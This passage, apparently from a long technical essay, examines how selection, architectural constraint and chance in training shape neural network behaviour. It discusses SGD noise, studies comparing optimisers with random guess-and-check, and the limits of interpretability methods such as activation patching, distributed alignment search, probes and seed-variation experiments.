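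Whether constraint is a rival to selection depends partly on what counts as a cause. A constraint is only background if a cause has to be part of a process or transfer energy, but it is a cause if anything that makes a difference to the outcome counts as one. The definition of a training cause is of the second kind, so the architecture can be a cause of a model's behaviour just as the data can. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the philosopher Roger Sansom to compare the evolution of lineages with and without a constraint. Researchers can make a similar comparison for models by training two architectures on the same data.

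An explanation that relies on constraint may also rely on selection. Donald Symons proposed that the female orgasm exists because the tissue responsible for orgasm forms in embryos before the sexes differ, and because selection strongly favours the male orgasm. The rival explanation is that selection favoured the trait directly in females, so the two differ in what selection acted on.

Forty years after the original paper, Olson (2019) argued in the subtitle of *Spandrels and trait delimitation* that there is "no such thing" as architectural constraint. But he credited Gould and Lewontin with a major methodological advance because they had prompted biologists to study the biases and limits of development. The explanation for a trait can also depend on how a researcher defines it. *Adaptationism and trait individuation* uses the human chin as an example. Sexual selection has probably had some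 effect on the chin's shape, but the protruding bone may be a by-product of other changes in the jaw and skull. Similarly, a researcher who asks why a model is "playful" may be asking about several habits with different origins.

Most participants agree that selection, constraint and drift all occur, but they disagree about how much each one matters. Gould and Lewontin regarded selection as the most important evolutionary mechanism, but objected that their opponents admitted the alternatives in principle and then confined them to cases too rare to matter. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack proposed testing whether a model of a trait that includes only selection predicts it as well as one that also includes drift or constraint. Repeating this test for many traits would show how often selection is enough by itself. It would not require dividing the credit for any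 single trait among the causes, which Lewontin had argued is impossible when causes interact.

### The three factors in one training step

The update rule for gradient descent can be written so that selection and drift appear separately:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · [g(w(t)) + ξ(t)]

Here g is the average gradient over the whole training set, and ξ is the sampling noise, or how much the current batch's gradient differs from that average. The average gradient is selection. The noise, which averages to zero, and the random starting weights are both sources of drift. Constraint enters through the architecture, the starting point and any earlier training, rather than as a separate term.

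The word "drift" has nearly the opposite meaning in stochastic calculus, which researchers often use to describe training in continuous time. There, drift is the systematic part of the motion, which corresponds to −g, and the random part is called diffusion. A claim that drift dominates early training may therefore mean that selection does.

The analogy with evolution has limits. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their genes. An ordinary training run changes a single set of weights in place. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help. Gould and Lewontin point out that a favourable new mutation with an advantage of s has a probability of only 2s of becoming established, so chance eliminates about 98 in 100 mutations with a 1% advantage. Gradient descent follows the gradient in the direction of improvement, so it doesn't depend on useful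 variants arising by chance. It can still miss a better solution if the loss would have to rise on the way there.

### Where chance accumulates

Consider a weight w whose best value is 0 and whose loss is ½hw². The curvature, h, measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value, and the average gradient is hw. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1 and the noise has variance 1. If the curvature is also 1, each step gives

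w(t+1) = 0.9 · w(t) − 0.1 · ξ(t)

Across many runs that differ only in their noise, let V be the variance of this weight. Each step multiplies the existing variance by 0.81 and adds 0.01, so V stops changing when

V = 0.81 · V + 0.01, which gives V = 0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.053

On a flat direction, where h = 0, nothing pulls the weight back. Each step adds 0.01 to the variance, which reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. The standard deviation is then about 3.2, compared with 0.23 for the weight under curvature 1. The starting point also matters for longer where the loss is flat. If both weights start at 3, the weight under curvature 1 averages about 0.02 after 50 steps, while the flat one still averages 3.

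The effects of chance therefore accumulate where selection is weak. A similar rule holds in population genetics. *Evolution as Explanation* (Kim, 2022) expresses the strength of selection relative to drift as the effective population size multiplied by the selection coefficient. When this product is around 1 or less, harmful variants commonly become fixed. Batch size is loosely analogous to population size, since averaging over b independent examples divides the noise variance by b.

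A direction in parameter space is flat if moving along it leaves the training loss unchanged. Moving along it may still change how the model responds to prompts unlike any in training, so two runs with the same loss can behave differently on those prompts purely by chance.

### Why the three cannot simply be added

The calculation above assumed the same noise everywhere. In a real network, the noise comes from differences between training examples, so it depends on the data and on the current weights. It can also depend on the curvature. Suppose a model has one weight and multiplies it by an input that is either +√h or −√h, and the correct answers contain random errors with variance 1. If it trains on one example at a time with squared-error loss, the curvature is h and the noise variance near the best weight is also h. With a learning rate of 0.1, the variance of the weight settles at

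V = 0.1 / (2 − 0.1h)

This is 0.053 for a curvature of 1 and 0.050 for a curvature of 0.01. The weaker selection no longer produces a larger spread, because the noise is weaker too. If the curvature is zero, the input is always zero, so there is no noise and the weight never moves. Runs then differ in this weight only because they started with different values. So one cannot tell from flatness alone how much batch noise has contributed.

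Noise can also push the weights in a consistent direction, even though it averages to zero. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, study this in a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. If the input is always 1 and the loss is ½(ab − y)², with an error of r = ab − y, one step gives

a(t+1)² − b(t+1)² = (1 − η²r²) · (a(t)² − b(t)²)

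Because r appears only as a square, small errors in either direction reduce the imbalance between the weights. Suppose the target y has mean 1 and random errors of variance 1. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 then has the same average loss, but the curvature at such a pair is a² + b², which is lowest when the weights are equal in size. If a run starts at a = 4 and b = 0.25 with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature falls from about 16 to about 6 after 10,000 steps. The noise causes this movement, since the average gradient is zero at every pair whose product is 1. The movement has a consistent direction, as selection does, but it does not lower the average loss.

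This example also shows that selection can determine what a network computes while leaving individual weights fairly free to vary. Training keeps the product near 1, but many pairs of weights give that product. Gould and Lewontin describe something similar in genetics. When many genes influence a trait, selection on each gene may be too weak to overcome drift.

Chance early in training can also determine which solutions selection can reach later. In the two-weight network, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are equally good. With a small learning rate, a run ends near a pair of weights with the same sign as the sum of its starting weights. These two solutions compute the same function, but different solutions in a larger network might not. Saphra's text classifiers may be an example, since some of them stayed in clusters that generalised differently.

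Gould and Lewontin's example is *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. Its populations on rocky, windy coasts almost always develop thick, white, squat shells, but at least 12 combinations of growth patterns produce them. Selection explains why the shells are thick and white, and history explains which combination a population has. The encyclopedia distinguishes this kind of obstacle, where a population would have to pass through worse solutions to reach another one, from an organism's inability to develop a form at all. Similarly, an architecture may be able to represent a solution that training does not reach, or it may be unable to represent the solution at all.

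### Whether the optimiser or the architecture explains generalisation

Researchers have tried to separate selection from constraint most directly in studies of generalisation, or how well a network handles examples it was not trained on. A large network can fit its training data in many ways. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) showed that some of these ways generalise badly. They trained small networks to fit 11 examples and get five others wrong. Ordinary training rarely finds such solutions, and low training loss alone cannot explain why.

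One explanation is that the architecture makes good solutions far more common than bad ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the evidence from studies of how weights map to functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and that random weights produce some functions orders of magnitude more often than others. The probability falls roughly exponentially as functions become more complex. Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks functions much as random sampling would if one kept only the networks that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues point out that this argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. In 2025 Mingard's group weakened random networks' bias towards simple functions, and generalisation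 got worse. This is better evidence that the bias matters than a correlation would be.

Another way to test the optimiser's role is to replace it. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network with 11 gradient methods and 2 other methods, and every method produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model. No particular optimiser is therefore necessary for good generalisation, but results still differed between optimisers, so the choice may still matter.

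Chiang and colleagues went further and removed directed search. Their "guess and check" procedure draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They found that optimisers without gradients, which they could run only on small training sets, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, reported that the result held when they changed the loss function but not when they replaced the network with an architecture they had designed to lack the usual bias. They therefore attributed the result to how the network turns weights into functions rather than to the loss.

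Guess and check produces random variants and discards those that fail. This is still selection in the biological sense, and it is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is. The experiment compares two ways of fitting the same data, only one of which follows the gradient.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the result of this comparison depends on how SGD's starting weights are drawn. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed networks 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, the SGD networks averaged 96.3%, while the guessed networks were unaffected.

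The large starting weights made the network's outputs so large that the loss was already low once the network classified every training image correctly, so the gradients became tiny and training effectively stopped. With a better starting scale, SGD kept lowering the loss and left a wider margin between the training images and the boundary separating the two classes. The starting scale therefore controlled how long selection could continue, and comparing optimisers at only one scale hid most of SGD's effect. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and it improved nearly all of them.

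They then varied the networks' width and depth. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but hardly changed those of guess and check, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. Deepening them made the guessed networks worse and either made the trained ones worse or made little difference, so they attributed the harm to the architecture. They could make these comparisons only on two-class problems with at most 32 training images, because guessing takes exponentially longer as the training set grows.

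The conclusion about depth may not hold elsewhere. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simplified stand-in for neural networks. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases, and can do worse than gradient descent, but that it improves with depth. So whether depth helps or harms random solutions seems to depend on the task or the amount of data.

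### How the answer changes with the amount of data

Peleg and Hein had found a large advantage for SGD, but E. Yang and colleagues, in a 2026 study with larger training sets, had often found that typical networks that fit the training data did as well or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. To test this without guessing weights at random until some fit, they restricted each weight to one of two values and used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights fit all the training images. They then compared the most common test accuracy among these settings with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient methods.

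The next table gives their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, for the base network of about 76,000 weights. In these runs gradient descent used the whole training set at every step. The last row is the typical random network's error rate divided by the trained network's.

| | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random network that fits the data | 28.5% | 66.6% | 75.0% |
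| Gradient descent | 58.7% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Advantage of gradient descent, in points | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The advantage in points fell in all 12 comparisons, which covered three architectures, two image datasets and two versions of gradient descent, as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images, it fell further in eight comparisons and rose in four. Three of the rises were about a point or less, and the other was 4.3 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

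This conclusion depends on whether the advantage is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. In the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises for the other two architectures on MNIST when gradient descent uses the whole training set, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The advantage in points therefore shrinks partly because both methods are getting closer to 100%. By either measure, the optimiser's effect depends on the amount of data, so there is no single answer to how much of generalisation is due to SGD. The authors also acknowledge that two-valued weights and small networks differ from the models people usually train.

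A theorem supports the architectural explanation for ordinary continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, imagine choosing at random among all settings of a large network's weights that fit the data. Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data, and the large one has width W and depth D. The small network corresponds to an enormous number of settings of the large one, so a random choice is likely to land on one that generalises. With n training examples, the probability of an error on a new example is, with high probability, at most on the order of

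w · d · W · D / n

ignoring logarithmic factors and the sizes of the input and output. Good generalisation therefore doesn't require a clever optimiser, provided that a small explanation exists and there are enough examples. This is only an upper limit for random choice, however, and gradient descent could still do much better. Madhow and Wang also say that nobody could feasibly run their random procedure, so the theorem cannot show that real training works this way.

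### How long the starting point matters

If random networks already favour simple functions, training might preserve that preference or replace it. To study this, Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at 25 starting scales with 10 seeds each. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, the networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images at every scale, but their average accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left this spread almost unchanged.

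Other training methods removed most or all of the difference. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reduced the spread to 4.3 points. A standard SGD recipe reduced it to 0.0 and reached 94.2% accuracy. That recipe combined a higher learning rate with momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), weight decay (which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step) and altered copies of the training images.

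Das and colleagues explain why longer training made so little difference by measuring the accumulated effect of batch noise. They add up η²/b over all steps, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The learning rate is squared for the same reason as in the two-weight example. At the low learning rate, the total was only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With a learning rate ten times higher and batches of 16, it reached about 4.7, and the spread fell from 22.8 points to 9.7. Batch noise can therefore reduce the influence of the starting point. The formulas come from simpler networks, though, and Das and colleagues use them as a guide to the experiments, not as a proof.

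They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from training, not from the random starting network. The experiment supports this only in part. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, so scaling up a layer's weights barely changes its initial output and mainly makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. The poor results at large weight scales may therefore reflect slow learning more than an initial preference among functions that survived training.

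A developer also chooses the starting scale, while the seed determines the particular weights drawn at that scale. Das and colleagues averaged over seeds, so a spread of 0.0 means that the scale had no effect on average accuracy. Two runs at the same scale could still make different mistakes.

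## Evidence from the finished model

Researchers who have only a model's final weights can still intervene on the model as often as they like, and many explanations of a model's behaviour rely only on such interventions.

### How researchers confirm a mechanism

Suppose researchers want to know how a model chooses between "is" and "are". They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet". For each prompt they record the model's scores for the two verbs (its logits) and take the difference:

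LD = logit("are") − logit("is")

They then guess which part of the network encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. This part may be an attention head, a group of neurons, or a direction (a weighted combination of many activations). To test the guess by activation patching, they run the model on the singular prompt but replace that part's activation with the one from the plural prompt. If the guess is right, LD should change from negative to positive. Ablating the part should also make the model worse at agreement, while ablating everything outside the proposed circuit should not.

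A more ambitious test checks whether a model implements a particular algorithm. If a model adds as people do on paper, it computes whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so moving the "carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Causal abstraction is the general framework for such tests. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two always give matching outputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction in the network's activations that best matches a variable in the algorithm.

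If intervening on a part of the model changes its behaviour as predicted, researchers know that the part can make that difference on the inputs they tested. But other parts might be able to do the same, and the model might not rely on this one when nobody intervenes. The result also doesn't show how training produced the part.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether these tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits allowed about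 536 interpretations each on average, for 45,543 explanations in all. Starting from the algorithm gave no unique answer either. They tried only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. XOR has just four possible inputs, apart from any added noise, so few inputs could reveal that an explanation is wrong. One therefore cannot infer from these counts how many explanations would survive in a language model. However, the problem also appeared in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from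 1s, whose last layers contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output.

Some of these explanations conflict only if each is taken to be complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node still produces the right output when the other is ablated, so A, B, and the two together all pass the faithfulness test as circuits. "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true, but it would be false to say that the network works only through A or only through B. Preferring the smallest circuit makes matters worse, because it eliminates the complete description and leaves a tie between the other two.

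A different intervention shows that A and B both matter. When X = 0, setting A to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, which would not happen if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead has the same effect, which rules out the explanation that only A matters.

When two pathways in a model are each sufficient to produce a behaviour, the behaviour is overdetermined, so ablating their nodes one at a time shows no effect. The two pathways do not necessarily have separate training causes, since a single dataset could have produced both.

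### Other components that compensate

Both nodes in that example are always active. In a language model, removing one component can also change what later ones do, an effect researchers call self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a case they named the hydra effect, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes as overdetermination.

Suppose one attention head adds 2 points to LD and a later head adds 1, but the later head adds 2.5 when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers LD by only half a point, from 3 to 2.5, even though that head added 2 points in the normal run. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a component. Holding the later head at its normal value during the ablation would reveal the full 2-point effect, but it would also create a combination of activations that may never occur in ordinary use.

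### Features the model does not use

Swapping activations avoids some of the problems of removing them, but it can produce the opposite error, making an unused signal look like a cause. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary English model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour.

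Simplify the model's internal state to two numbers, (g, n). The first is the unused neuron, with g = −1 for "the man" and g = +1 for "the woman". The second decides the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so let n = −0.5 for both. Now take the direction halfway between the two axes, u = (1, 1)/√2, and swap only the component along u from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt:

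(−1, −0.5) + [(2, 0) · u] u = (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Since n is now positive, the model produces a plural verb. The subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses gender for this. The chosen direction combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that affects the output. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can always create one if two such directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

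They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained an intervention that made the gender of a singular subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Nobody would propose that as a real rule of English, so it does little harm. Their second case involves the carried 1 in addition, and it is more troubling because a respected interpretability benchmark had proposed this as a plausible feature of a model that adds. The benchmark's rotations had failed to find the feature in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible map seemed to find it.

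To check this, Sutter and colleagues moved the model's internal state around the two-dimensional space the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only moving along the other changed the answer by 10. In the same test on genuine subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. They consider this strong evidence that the model does not need the feature, but not proof, because of self-repair. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else.

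### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can also activate a pathway that lies dormant in normal use. In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which interventions do this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved the problem by planting such pathways themselves, in four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has the activation

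a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the signal reaching a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than u · x ever gets on the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on every prompt and the model behaves as before, but an intervention that pushes the signal past b activates it. Switching the planted units off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". The table gives the percentage of successful DAS interventions in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. The ranges cover three kinds of pathway, all of which push individual neurons outside their normal range.

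| | "He" or "she" | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS searches for the direction that changes the answer most reliably, so it finds a planted shortcut when that is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen also blocked DAS from using the part of the activations that carried most of the genuine signal. It still succeeded 12% to 26% of the time on GPT-2's pronoun task, always through the planted units.

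On the pronoun task, two common measures of whether an altered activation resembles a natural one did worse than guessing at catching these cases, because the interventions that took the wrong route looked more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen's method keeps later neurons within their natural ranges and measures how much of the decision survives. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for the pathways in the table. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models for a fourth kind of pathway, which kept each neuron within its normal range and made only their combination unusual.

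The planted pathways prove that the error is possible, but they don't show how common it is. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in any task relied on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests only that out-of-range errors are rare, because the same check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. The restricted searches in Qwen2.5-7B were an exception to the low rate. In one set, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task seemed to depend on neurons outside their range. Liu and Chen call these candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm which route the model normally uses.

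### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies a similar test to neural networks by running an analysis on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned the mechanism the analysis is meant to find.

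Its experiments use probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. The first compared BERT with 100 copies whose weights had been randomised. Probes on every layer of the real BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When predicting parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. Probes can work on random copies because the words of a sentence already contain much of this information, and some of it survives the random layers.

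The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's word representations accounted for about 45% of the variation before passing through any layers, and about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The real model's last layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, so training had taught those layers something about location. But the random copies kept the trained word representations, so the comparison measures only what training the later layers added.

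This control matters for any claim about training causes, because if a structure is just as visible in an untrained network, there may be nothing for the data or the objective to explain. Probes provide only observational evidence. Causal abstraction uses interventions, but Sutter and colleagues point out that it can match any network to any algorithm if it allows arbitrary nonlinear maps.

### One algorithm or two for modular addition

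Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers have found apparently different mechanisms behind the same behaviour. Numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 59. Many of these networks represented each number a as a point on a circle:

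(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

Here k is a whole number, and one network uses several circles with different values of k. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of getting from these points to the sum. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b. It gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. The Pizza algorithm takes the point midway between a and b and uses the line from the centre through that point. Its score is

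|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A Pizza network compensates by combining circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

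Zhong and colleagues could not use accuracy to tell the algorithms apart, because all the networks they classified this way got every test sum right. Instead, they measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the difference between a and b. On a scale where low values indicate Pizza and high values indicate Clock, a network with constant attention got 0.17 and one with ordinary attention got 0.85. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

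They then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with attention below a threshold looked like Pizza, those above it looked like Clock, and wider networks had a higher threshold. The architecture was therefore a training cause of the mechanism, although it made no difference to the answers. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged numbers on circles by the team's strict criterion. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity and lists this study among seven that found it.

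Later papers argue that Clock and Pizza are variants of one algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the theorem lets you identify a whole number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows the sum to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several circles together leave only one.

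In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. They grouped the neurons that shared a value of k and studied the signals each group received. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these signals, and the points filled a disc, as happens when a network adds two points on a circle. A true Clock would have put them only on the rim. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

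Whether Clock and Pizza conflict depends on how detailed the explanation is. Both are compatible with the claim that the network places numbers on circles and combines several circles. But the same network cannot both multiply a circle's coordinates before this layer and only add them, and for the published Clock network the reanalysis supports addition. The two networks do differ in some way, so their scores of 0.17 and 0.85 still need explaining. If the later papers are right, though, changing the attention altered how the networks carried out the same algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues were wrong to infer that it selected a different one.

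### How far better tests narrow the field

Researchers can reply that each of these failures suggests a harder test. Explanations that agree on every input tried so far may disagree on others, as the Clock and Pizza formulas do about 1 + 7 on a single circle. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore favour explanations that succeed on data unavailable when they were devised and that are hard to adjust when new results contradict them. They cite a dispute in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, each apparently valid.

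A second improvement is to name the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p can fall as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test is practical even for large models. It checks only whether the result would appear without the learned computation. Other alternative explanations need other controls, such as shuffled labels or partly trained checkpoints.

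More varied interventions also help, because they can eliminate wrong explanations but never one that is exactly right. It can be hard to know which interventions to add, however. The choice was obvious in the network with nodes A and B, but a large model may have a backup pathway that operates only in certain contexts. Liu and Chen improved the search by penalising directions that put later layers into unnatural states. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem when they barred the search from the genuine signal, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

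If several explanations still fit the evidence, researchers can report all of them, with an estimate of how much the result varies between datasets and analysis choices. A developer may not need to narrow them down further. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being unique, and an intervention that reliably stops an unwanted reply is useful even if it works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The remaining alternatives are a problem only when someone claims to have found the mechanism the model itself uses.

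Even if only one mechanism could explain a model's behaviour, identifying it would not show how training produced it. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had three main circles, which gave 99.7% accuracy alone, and three more, which gave only 16.7%. The extra circles work best for exactly those input pairs that the main ones handle badly. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to correct these errors, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. If so, they are vestigial, but they could also be a by-product, and the finished network does not show which explanation is correct.

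## Evidence from models that differ only in their random seed

A single trained network, such as the Pizza network with its three extra circles, cannot show whether the same structures would form in another run. Researchers can test this by repeating the same training many times, changing only the seed, and studying the resulting models as a population.

Training several models that differ only in their random seed shows how much of a behaviour is due to chance. Suppose a model answers in French 40% of the time, or 12% without the French text in its pre-training, and the seed alone makes each rate vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer trains one model with the text and one without, the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of about 14 points, half the size of the effect. With ten models of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between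 the average rates falls to about 4.5 points.

The runs also differ in their internal mechanisms, so researchers can check whether models in which a mechanism is stronger also show more of the behaviour, without changing the mechanism. In Saphra's grid, this is correlational evidence from finished models.

### Equal scores and different rules

In an early study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the classifier, the small output layer that produces the answer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average.

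The team then tested the models on sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will classify it as an implication. Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the models. The ordinary test did not reveal this variation because matching words and understanding grammar usually lead to the same answer on it.

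McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many low points that are equally attractive to the network. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja, Saphra and colleagues found that the models that succeeded on such sentences lay in a separate basin from those that failed. The training data were therefore compatible with either strategy, and chance during fine-tuning determined which one a model adopted. Since all the models started from the same pre-trained weights, the experiment does not show how much variation chance in pre-training would add.

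### When a difference between seeds is real

Two runs can also differ in score because of the particular examples in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the training data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

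Luck on individual images explains nearly all of this spread. Suppose that a share εᵢ of all runs misclassifies image i, and that a network's error on one image says nothing about its errors on others. Across runs, accuracy on n images then has the variance

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For example, suppose that every run gets 9,000 of the 10,000 images right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Accuracy then averages 95% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The best of several thousand runs will probably score above 95.5%, although it is no better than the rest. For Jordan's fully trained networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set.

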